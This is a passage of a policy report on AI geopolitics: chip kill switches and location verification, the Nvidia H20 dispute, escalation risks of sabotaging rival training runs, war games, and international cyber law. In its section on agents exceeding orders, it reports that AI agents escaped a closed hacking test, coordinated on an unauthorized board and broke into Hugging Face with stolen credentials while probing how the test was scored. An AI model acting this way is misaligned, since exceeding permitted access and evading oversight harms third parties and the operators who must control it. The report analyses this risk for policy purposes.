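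*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes estimating how long a country would need, from different starting points, to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. Such estimates would help show how long a ruined project would take to recover, including one that restarted from downloaded weights. Developers and governments have reason to keep the longest recovery times secret, because a rival that saw a published estimate of six months would conclude that sabotage was worth trying.

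## Remote shut-off of exported AI chips

Disabling a large share of a rival's AI chips with malware would be difficult, but the company that made the chips might be able to do it without breaking into the rival's systems. Chinese developers rely heavily on chips from the American company Nvidia. If those chips contained a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a machine remotely, the US government could in principle stop a Chinese training run by sending a signal or withholding one. There is no public evidence that any Nvidia chip contains a kill switch, but the suspicion that some might has already affected the chip trade.

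### How a supplier could keep power over chips it has sold

A location check shows where a chip is but doesn't shut it off. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key built in at the factory, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away.

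Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies has gaps, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. An owner can slow the replies to hide the chip's location, or use private lines faster than the ordinary internet to make it seem closer than it is. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply at all. They still rate the method as highly effective because it would make smuggling more expensive. They estimate that the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

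A renewable license would give the supplier control over a chip, which would run at full speed only while it held a valid certificate that the supplier or a government had to keep renewing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license lapses. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea works commercially. A license that could withstand a hostile government with the chip in its own laboratory would need more research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for chips containing them to become widespread. By that estimate, if work began now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

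Firmware updates could change chips that customers already own. Nvidia's H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and Avellar and Grunewald expect location checks to arrive through an update. An update could also carry a disabling instruction, but the owner would have to install it, and a cautious owner would test it on one machine first. An owner who refused every update would avoid this risk but miss fixes for known security flaws.

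A hidden kill switch would need no cooperation from the owner, because it would be in the chip from the start.

| Mechanism | What the supplier could do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Learn roughly where a working chip is | Exists; Nvidia requires it of some foreign customers |
| Firmware update | Change a chip's behavior if the owner installs the update | Exists as ordinary maintenance |
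| Renewable license | Slow or stop a chip by declining to renew | Proposed |
| Hidden kill switch | Stop a chip without the owner's consent | Chinese regulators suspect it; Nvidia denies it |
| Rented computing | Suspend a customer's account | Exists, and cloud companies use it routinely |

The last row is the closest to a working off-switch. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and the operators can close their accounts. The customers would keep any model weights they had copied elsewhere and could look for another provider.

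### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale there in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July, and Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's security controls.

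According to TRT World, the regulator gave two reasons for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. Neither is strong evidence about the H20. The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, had not advanced since its introduction in May, and a proposal to add tracking suggests that the chips lack it. Ansari rates remote disabling as still needing research, which is evidence against the experts' claim, although a secret program wouldn't appear in published papers.

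The suspicion had some basis, however. Anonymous sources told Reuters in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*. The report concerned devices in the shipments, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products. On August 5, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to the chips themselves to improve location tracking, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

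Nvidia immediately denied having any backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued that any built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because whoever found it could use it. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its main precedent was the Clipper chip of 1993, which the National Security Agency designed to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way in. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor itself damaged users' confidence.

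Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, but the security point holds regardless. The company objected to permanent hardware controls and approved of optional software that customers install knowingly. This position allowed for the location tool it was demonstrating privately by December, which customers could choose to install, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

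The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs". It also reported a claim by Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. Such proof would be very hard for a supplier to give. It could open its designs to inspectors, but they would also have to confirm that the finished chips, with tens of billions of transistors each, matched those designs.

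Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing a different chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times first described this as a ban on all Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word "all", as Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted.

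Fear of a kill switch was probably only part of the reason for the September order. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, links the order to Beijing's effort to promote Chinese chips and notes that it came days after a Chinese finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. China would hardly have approved those purchases if it had been convinced that Washington could turn off Nvidia's chips, unless it thought commercial companies could take a risk that the army and ministries could not.

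### Tracking becomes a condition of sale

The Chip Security Act was the main American attempt to require location checks. As introduced in 2025, it would have given chipmakers 180 days to add them and ordered a study of further measures, such as protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is computing, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026 allows a year and is less specific about the method. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic audits alone would satisfy it. Owners who knew the audit date could move chips beforehand. The act is meant to find diverted chips, and neither version's main requirement would let the government turn them off.

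The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that requiring location checks on chips would create new security holes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already report data such as temperature and power use, so adding location would change little technically. This argument is stronger for a tool that only sends information than for one that also accepts commands.

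Nvidia's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its actions that month support it. On November 30 it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia has described it as "read-only telemetry" that cannot disable a chip, according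 to Parameter.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. One of the related measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

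Sales of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, have also stopped. The Trump administration had allowed them case by case, and a US official called them "minimal" in July 2026. By November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the chip under those licenses. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Washington is pushing Chinese developers toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon by refusing to sell, and Beijing is doing the same by discouraging purchases. Analysts disagree about how quickly those suppliers can take over. Ansari cites one who says Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another who says some Chinese designs are close to recent Western ones.

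### Leverage that shrinks with time

A working shut-off switch would let a state avoid most of the difficulties of a cyberattack. The state would not have to spend months breaking in or maintain hidden access that the rival's engineers might find. It could also disable chips in many buildings at once, which would be hard to do with malware. But the attack would be overt, and few victims would have trouble identifying the attacker if only their American chips stopped working.

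A remote shut-off might also work only once. The buyer would then remove its remaining American chips or find a way to isolate them, and customers in other countries would wonder whether theirs could be shut off too. Threatening to use the switch would hurt the United States almost as much as using it, because the threat would reveal that the switch existed and give the buyer time to prepare. The American government would probably also need the chipmaker's help, and the company would lose much of its foreign business.

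The switch would become less effective over time even if nobody used or discovered it. Suppose China had 60 units of computing power on American chips and 40 on its own, bought no more chips from the United States, and doubled its domestic stock every year. The last column uses the rule of thumb that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years.

| Time | Domestic computing | Share that Washington could shut off | Setback |
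|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 60% | 4.8 to 9.6 months |
| After one year | 80 | 43% | 2.9 to 5.8 months |
| After two years | 160 | 27% | 1.7 to 3.3 months |
| After three years | 320 | 16% | 0.9 to 1.8 months |

These numbers are invented, and domestic growth could be much slower. But they show that a supplier that ever meant to use the switch would have an awkward incentive to use it soon. They also show that export controls conflict with kill switches, since a government can't turn off chips it refused to sell. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both export controls and chips that need periodic authorization, but they aim to leave smugglers with fewer working chips.

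Suspicion that exported chips contain a shut-off switch erodes the supplier's leverage as using one would, but more slowly. The supplier loses sales and the buyer develops alternatives, whether or not the switch exists. A supplier without a switch therefore suffers some of the same losses as one that has it, and its only possible gain is that the buyer may be more cautious about running its most important work on foreign chips.

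### If someone else finds the switch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports a good deal of AI regulation through chips, but warns that malicious actors, or AI systems that have escaped human control, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure. They would need the secret key that authorizes a shutdown, or a flaw in the design. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could take apart and study individual chips but could not realistically modify thousands this way. A few chips would be enough to find a hidden switch.

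The United States would have more to lose from such a discovery. If Nvidia built the switch into every chip, American data centers would contain it too, and they hold far more AI computing power than China's do. Nvidia could limit the danger by putting the switch only in models made for China, such as the H20, but Chinese engineers could then look for it by comparing those models with the ordinary ones.

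### Chipmaking machines and Norwegian buses

Suppliers of other equipment can reportedly already shut it off remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the Dutch company ASML had assured officials it could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The machines belong to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which reportedly had its own ways of disabling them. Owner and supplier would probably both want to keep the machines from an occupier, so this is quite different from a switch meant to be used against a customer. ASML has never been allowed to sell that type of machine to China. Its older machines there need regular servicing, and the third measure in the defense bill, the Match Act, would require American permission to service restricted tools. Refusing permission would be a slow and entirely open way to shut down a factory.

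Western governments have had similar worries about Chinese equipment. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator in Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong inside a mine, cut off from outside signals. It found that the manufacturer could reach the bus remotely for software updates and diagnostics, and concluded that Yutong could in theory use this access to stop it. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had tried, but Danish and British authorities began looking into their own buses. Ruter tested the equipment and published a specific finding, which the Chinese regulator did not do with the H20. Such suspicions are still hard to dispel, because the same remote access can be used to maintain equipment or to shut it down.

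### A switch that both sides know about

A hidden switch can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. A joint off-switch like the one MAIM's supporters suggest would be public, so each side could take it into account in its plans. Ansari describes proposals for chips that would begin certain operations only if a group of governments approved, and rates this kind of control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Designers would have to decide who held the keys and what would happen if one government failed to answer.

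The voting rule matters most. If the United States and China both had to approve each large training run, either could block the other's runs, but if both had to approve a shutdown, neither could stop the other without its consent. In a group of five, with three approvals needed to start a run, any three members could block it, but no country could do so alone. Under such a system, the United States would still have to put chips under partial foreign control, and it has far more of them to put at risk.

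A cruder method needs no new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a country could unplug a data center to show it had stopped, and others could check this from the site's power use and perhaps its heat. Because the country would still control the plug, this would work only if its government had agreed to stop.

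## How sabotage of an AI project could escalate

A government could underestimate the risk of sabotaging a rival's training run if it judged that risk by past cyberattacks. States have broken into one another's computers for decades, and the victims have almost never responded with military force, but most of these operations were spying or small disruptions. No state has yet attacked a project that its rival thought might determine which of them would dominate the other.

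### The record so far

In a paper for the Cato Institute, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined about 270 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. More than half were espionage, and few aimed at a decisive effect. They conclude that attacks "do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". In earlier data, which end in 2014, rivals responded mostly to the milder incidents, and their responses were about as severe as the original attacks.

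States have used force against hackers at least twice. In 2015 an American drone killed a hacker who worked for the Islamic State in Syria, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Both states were already fighting the groups they hit. There appears to be no public case of one state bombing another over a cyberattack.

Some of the operations that drew no military response did serious damage. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by an American estimate. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an article from the Hoover Institution was about whether cyber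 operations could draw NATO into the war. On the day of the invasion, a Russian cyberattack on a satellite network had cut the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany, and no NATO country used force in response.

The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described war games and surveys in which cyber operations also seemed to moderate international crises. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, concluded that such operations give leaders an "escalatory offramp", a way to act without sending in the military. When researchers offered people in an imagined crisis a wide range of responses, most of those who chose cyber options were trying to calm things down. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes on the country, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers instead.

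In a 2019 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were considerably less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against attacks that did the same damage by other means. Because the damage was the same, the difference reflects how the attack was carried out.

The Council on Foreign Relations reported similar restraint in American war games and offered two explanations. The United States may feel able to absorb a cyberattack because its conventional and nuclear forces are so strong, or a cyberattack may not provoke the gut reaction that a bomb does. The second explanation might also apply to China, but the first applies less because China's forces are weaker.

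Some of these publications are also not independent of each other. Jensen and Valeriano wrote both the Cato paper and the 2019 brief, and part of the brief's evidence comes from their own study of cyber rivals, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which examined that evidence. The survey by Kreps and Schneider and the American war games, which were run by other researchers, support the same conclusion.

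### Stokes's application to AI

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, applied this reasoning to AI in the August 2026 report from CNAS. One option he considers for the United States, if China were about to develop AGI first, is to sabotage the Chinese systems through infiltrators or hacking. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that such sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, his reason is that states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal conduct short of war. He considers missiles and bombs the most dangerous option.

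The lack of a war after 270 cyber operations limits the risk of escalation but does not remove it. When something has never happened in n independent trials, the 95% confidence upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n. If none of the 270 operations led to military force, the chance per operation could still be as high as 1.1%. A government trying to freeze a rival's progress might need twelve attempts a year. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one military response would be 11% in a year and 30% over three years. The real chance for ordinary hacking is probably much lower, but ordinary hacking makes up nearly all of the sample, so the sample is weak evidence about sabotage of AI projects.

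The sample also includes only operations that governments chose to carry out. They presumably rejected plans that they thought might start a war, so the record is evidence that officials are fairly good at choosing safe operations, but it is little evidence about the ones they turned down. The Cato paper adds that few of the operations compelled the enemy to do anything. An attack that resembles the past ones is therefore unlikely to provoke a war, but it is also unlikely to stop a country from building superintelligence, and an attack strong enough to do that would have almost no precedent.

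### Higher stakes

Cyber operations may have stayed mild because stronger ones were too difficult. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, finds that they have mostly had tactical effects and have been limited mainly by a shortage of highly skilled people. He expects AI to ease that shortage. If he is right, the leading AI countries will soon lose one of the limits that kept past operations mild. For now, though, the limit remains. As an essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes, cyberattacks have never broadly disabled an adversary's society, even in the war in Ukraine.

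The victim's stakes would also be higher than in most past cases. Wildeford and Delaney think a race to superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis. But Delaney also argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear deterrent. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every warhead mechanically, perhaps with swarms of tiny drones, would probably leave dozens ready to launch. A government that trusted this argument could lose the AI race without losing its independence, so it would have less reason to fight over a ruined training run, though Delaney thinks China probably won't trust the argument.

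High stakes probably push the saboteur toward escalation more than they push the victim. A victim that lost two months of training would nearly always see war with a nuclear power as worse than the loss. But if a saboteur believed its rival was a few months from permanent dominance and its first attack failed, accepting the failure would mean accepting the outcome it feared most. It might then try a more destructive attack, as on the escalation ladder that MAIM proposes, even if the victim had not retaliated. Research on cyber escalation focuses mainly on how victims respond, so it would miss this route to war.

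### What players do when they fall behind

The same pattern appears in *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. Players usually form four teams representing governments, such as those of China and the United States, and large technology companies. The teams compete for researchers, computing power and data while facilitators describe the consequences of their choices. In 2024 the game's developers published the lessons facilitators drew from 43 games over four years.

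In simulations of AI development, companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the simulation's developers said this worry had grown over time. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

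The developers' lessons are based on the facilitators' recollections, so they show that players sometimes chose force, but not how often they did or what they had tried first. The facilitators also decide how powerful AI becomes, and the losing team has a strong reason to act if AI transforms the world within an afternoon. RAND's Breakwater game, introduced in April 2026, is more relevant here because it deals directly with attacks meant to slow a rival's AI progress.

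Games of this kind are good at revealing options that planners had overlooked and information that players wish they had, but they are poor at measuring probabilities because the stakes aren't real and the same few dozen players may share the same assumptions. A more informative design repeats one game many times and changes a single condition between groups. Researchers have used a game called Signal this way, according to War on the Rocks, because real cases of deterrence failing are scarce. To test Stokes's claim, researchers could give every group the same ruined training run and vary only how it was ruined. Kreps and Schneider have already tried a simple version of this with the public.

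### Civilian and military work in one data center

A saboteur who aimed at a rival's AI research could hit its armed forces by accident. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion, and the same companies provide much of the computing for American AI. They keep classified work in separate facilities, but much routine military work, such as moving supplies, is unclassified and could run at the same sites as AI research. A Chinese agency looking at a commercial site from outside couldn't easily tell what else ran there. An American agency would have the same difficulty with a Chinese cloud company, since Beijing expects private firms to support the armed forces.

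James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, described a similar danger in 2018 and called it entanglement. The United States, Russia and China use some of the same satellites and radars for conventional and nuclear operations, so an enemy that attacked them only to win a conventional battle might look as if it was preparing a nuclear first strike. The comparison is imperfect because AI data centers do not control nuclear weapons, as far as anyone knows, but an attack on one could be misread in a similar way. For example, country A might shut down the cooling at a site where country B is training a model and B's navy schedules its tankers. In a quiet month, B would lose a few days of training, but if the two navies were facing each other at the time, B's commanders may think that a war has begun.

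The measures proposed to keep MAIM stable would not remove this risk. Building data centers far from cities would reduce civilian deaths in a missile strike, but a remote site can still host a navy's software. Governments could keep military work out of buildings used for frontier training and tell their rivals so, but the rivals might not believe them, and armed forces will most want to use the most capable models.

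### A fault or an attack

Much of the appeal of covert sabotage is that it cannot escalate if the rival's engineers blame a bug. It is more dangerous for the rival's government to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, which could happen if it expected sabotage, because large training runs fail every few hours anyway.

How officials interpreted a failure would depend heavily on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose two large sites lose power in the same week, and that such a coincidence is 20 times more likely if someone is attacking than if nobody is. In calm times, officials might have put the chance that an attack was under way at 1%, and the outages would raise it to 17%. During a crisis they might have started at 20%, and the same outages would raise it to 83%. Officials in a crisis might therefore retaliate on evidence that in calm times they would have left engineers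 to investigate.

The victim of a cyberattack can suspect the wrong country, as some US officials did when they suspected Iraq in February 1998. Hackers had broken into hundreds of military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Investigators found that the hackers were two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them. The investigation took a few weeks, and the officials had time to wait for the result.

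In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps argues that ambiguity before AGI arrives raises the risk of miscalculation. Officials wouldn't know how close a rival was to AGI, and an unexplained failure at home would add to the confusion.

Once a state's covert sabotage is discovered, its rivals also have little reason to believe its denials. If state A tampers with one of state B's training runs and B finds out, B has good reason to suspect A of every later failure. A could then face retaliation for a failure it didn't cause, such as a fault in an electrical transformer.

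### Pressure to strike before access is lost

Hidden access to a rival's network does not last, because the owner may replace the equipment, fix the flaw or find the intruder. A missile in a silo remains usable while a president waits for better information, but an agency that waits to use its access may lose it.

Suppose state A thinks there is a 40% chance that a project in state B is dangerous, and three more months of spying would settle the question. Sabotage has a 50% chance of working, and the project will not finish within the three months. If A were certain to keep its access to the project, waiting would always be better, because A would avoid attacking a harmless project and lose nothing. If A has a 15% chance of losing access each month, it has only a 61% chance of still having access after three months. Attacking now is then better if stopping a dangerous project is worth more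 than about eight times the harm of attacking a harmless one. With a 5% monthly risk, the threshold is about 21 times, and with a 30% risk it is less than five. A nervous government would therefore act on weaker evidence when its rival is improving its security more quickly.

A state that threatens cyber sabotage faces a similar problem. It can test a missile in public and still use others like it later. But according to War on the Rocks, demonstrating a cyber weapon can weaken the threat because the target then repairs the flaw that made the weapon possible. A government that wanted to warn its rival would have to give up some of its best access to the rival's systems or make a vague claim that the rival might not believe. This makes it tempting to attack without warning.

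Spies and saboteurs use the same kind of access, so B's engineers may find an intruder without learning whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) argues that even defensive spying can look like preparation for an attack. If B assumes sabotage, it may decide to use its own access to A's systems before A discovers it.

### Retaliation through power, water and transport

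China has spent years gaining access to American infrastructure. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, has broken into organizations on Guam, the Pacific island whose bases would matter in a war over Taiwan. American agencies concluded in February 2024 that the group was preparing for a crisis, partly because some of its victims had little value for ordinary spying. One was a small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the intruders stayed for more than 300 days.

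China publicly denies responsibility, but The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had been less categorical at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and as a warning about American support for Taiwan. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had likewise placed potentially disruptive software in Russia's power grid.

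How China retaliates could depend on which American systems its hackers can enter. If the United States sabotaged a training run at DeepSeek, an equivalent response would damage a run at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the newest American data centers are among the hardest places to enter, and Chinese hackers have already been inside ports and water utilities. Beijing might attack those instead, so sabotage that destroyed two months of a company's computing could lead to an attack that left a town without water. American leaders would probably regard that attack as far more serious than the original sabotage, whatever Beijing intended.

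The Red Kraken exercise, which CSIS ran on July 21, 2026, gives some idea of how escalation might work. In its scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China had effectively quarantined Taiwan and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on transport. Members of two House committees, from both parties, played the US government, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

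Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, airports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as misinformation and the software that plans shipments. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

| Move | What the American players did | What the agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defenses across old and new targets | West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days |
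| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs | Ports again, along with logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers, terminals and government customers |
| 3 | Continued to defend a broad range of targets | Undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, including their training data |

Railways and airlines kept running in the first move, and CSIS concluded that China would gain mainly through delay and uncertainty. Military cargo would miss its ships, and American leaders would spend time working out whether China was sending a signal or starting a war.

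The scoring rule favored the attacker. If each side had 20 tokens and the defenders placed two on each of ten targets, an attacker that could see this would win four targets by placing five tokens on each. The agent planned its attacks after the Americans had set up their defenses, so its success is better evidence of the difficulty of defending everything than of the skill of Chinese hackers. The exercise also did not test escalation, and CSIS lists escalation risk among the things future games should vary. Still, three to five days of disruption at a few ports is a plausible scale for a first reply to sabotage, and much smaller than the disasters people often imagine.

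American players in war games have responded cautiously to such attacks. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes three games in which they faced crises at home and abroad at the same time. They agreed that recovery at home came first, but disagreed on whether the public would need to see a sharp retaliation abroad. One player wanted a visible response and complained that with covert and cyber options, "nobody's gonna know about it". The researchers expected players to choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and expected fear of rapid escalation to restrain them more against a near-equal such as China than against Iran.

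This is fairly reassuring about how the United States would answer one attack on its ports, but the demand for a visible response is a concern. A secret reply lets both governments pretend nothing happened, which is probably one reason cyber conflicts stay small. If Americans had no water for a week, a president might find a secret reply was not enough.

### Agents that go further than their orders

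States have lost control of malware before. NotPetya did most of its damage outside the country it was aimed at, and Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. Both copied themselves too widely but still followed the code their programmers had written, whereas an AI agent given a goal can choose a target that nobody selected.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly closed test of their hacking skills. To complete the test, they broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

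The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, and the company disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find out until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese data center, Beijing might have spent that week deciding how to retaliate against the United States, and American officials would have denied responsibility in good faith.

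An intelligence agency would presumably supervise a sabotage operation more closely than OpenAI supervised a test. It could tell agents which machines to leave alone and require a person to approve each destructive step. But supervision needs a connection that defenders can detect, and it takes time that an agency might not have. If A told its agents to delay a training run by a month, the surest way might be to damage the data center's software supplier, which might also serve a hospital or a dam. B would see the damage but not A's instructions, and would naturally assume that A had intended it. That would make it hard for A to use the attack as a measured warning.

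Governments are moving toward using AI agents in cyber operations. Just Security notes that the US government has promised in its cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for network defense and disruption. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-backed group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets worldwide and automated 80% to 90% of the work. People still made some of the decisions in that campaign, and its purpose was espionage. The Hugging Face agents had less supervision and were running in a test that no government had ordered. There is no public case of a state's own agents exceeding their orders in an attack.

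### Strikes on data centers

If sabotage did lead to open force, data centers would be obvious targets. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in the first days of its war with the United States and Israel. Ukraine struck sites belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, the same year. Both strikes were part of wars that had already begun, so neither shows what would follow a strike in peacetime. Ukraine had been hitting oil refineries and air bases inside Russia for years, so for Moscow a data center was one more target among many.

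Iran's attack is the more relevant precedent because its target belonged to an American company but was in a third country. American developers are building very large sites in the Gulf, and a state that wanted to retaliate for sabotage with force might prefer to strike one of those rather than a target in the United States. It is hard to infer from the March attacks how the United States would respond to such a strike, because it was already bombing Iran. TechRadar states that the strikes took American warfighting systems offline but gives no details. The confirmed outages affected ordinary customers in the region.

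Stokes writes that bombing Chinese data centers would cross a major threshold that neither country has crossed with the other. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, soon responded to his report. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and reminded readers that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat.

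The commentary attacks the idea of bombing and doesn't discuss hacking separately. That fits the view that states treat the two very differently, though a newspaper that wants to embarrass Washington would choose the more shocking proposal anyway. Chinese officials may also be reluctant to say how they would respond to cyber sabotage, because a stated limit would tell the United States how much it could do without a response. Since they haven't stated one, American planners have to estimate it with no recorded attack on a frontier AI project to go by.

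## What international law says about cyber operations against foreign data centers

No treaty deals specifically with states' cyber operations against each other. The rules come from the United Nations Charter of 1945 and from customary international law, the general practice that states accept as binding. The best-known attempt to apply these rules to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts brought together by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. The manual is not binding, because only states can make international law, but many governments have since published positions that draw on it.

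In the earlier example, country A introduces small errors into a training run at a data center in country B, delaying the model by two months. B can complain even if a private company owns the data center, because a state's rights extend to private property on its territory. A's operation could be a violation of B's sovereignty, a prohibited intervention, a use of force or an armed attack, in rising order of seriousness. B may do more in response to a more serious breach.

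### Sovereignty over private computers

A state has authority over the computers on its territory, but governments disagree about whether another state breaks the law merely by interfering with them. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* takes the strictest view, that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* takes a similar view and mentions unauthorized penetration of networks, disruption and damage.

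The United Kingdom takes the opposite view. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech, Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said that sovereignty alone was not a clear enough basis for a separate rule against cyber operations. The United States takes a position between these views in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). It holds that remote operations on foreign computers are not automatically illegal, especially if they have little or no effect, but that some could be illegal even if they involve neither force nor intervention. It does not specify which ones. Most states that have taken a position apply sovereignty to cyberspace, according to the European Society of International Law, which calls Britain the "arch sceptic".

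France and China would therefore probably regard the degraded training run as illegal if it happened to them. Britain would have to find that it was a prohibited intervention, and the United States has left itself room to decide either way. The Tallinn Manual doesn't settle the question because its experts could not agree on whether operations that destroy data or temporarily disable a system violate sovereignty.

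These positions can work against the governments that hold them. If US agencies are right that the Chinese state is behind Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American utilities, those intrusions would be illegal on China's own view. The narrower views held by the United States and Britain give their agencies more freedom to act, but they also give Washington weaker legal grounds to object if China covertly degrades an American training run.

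### Whether covert sabotage can be coercive

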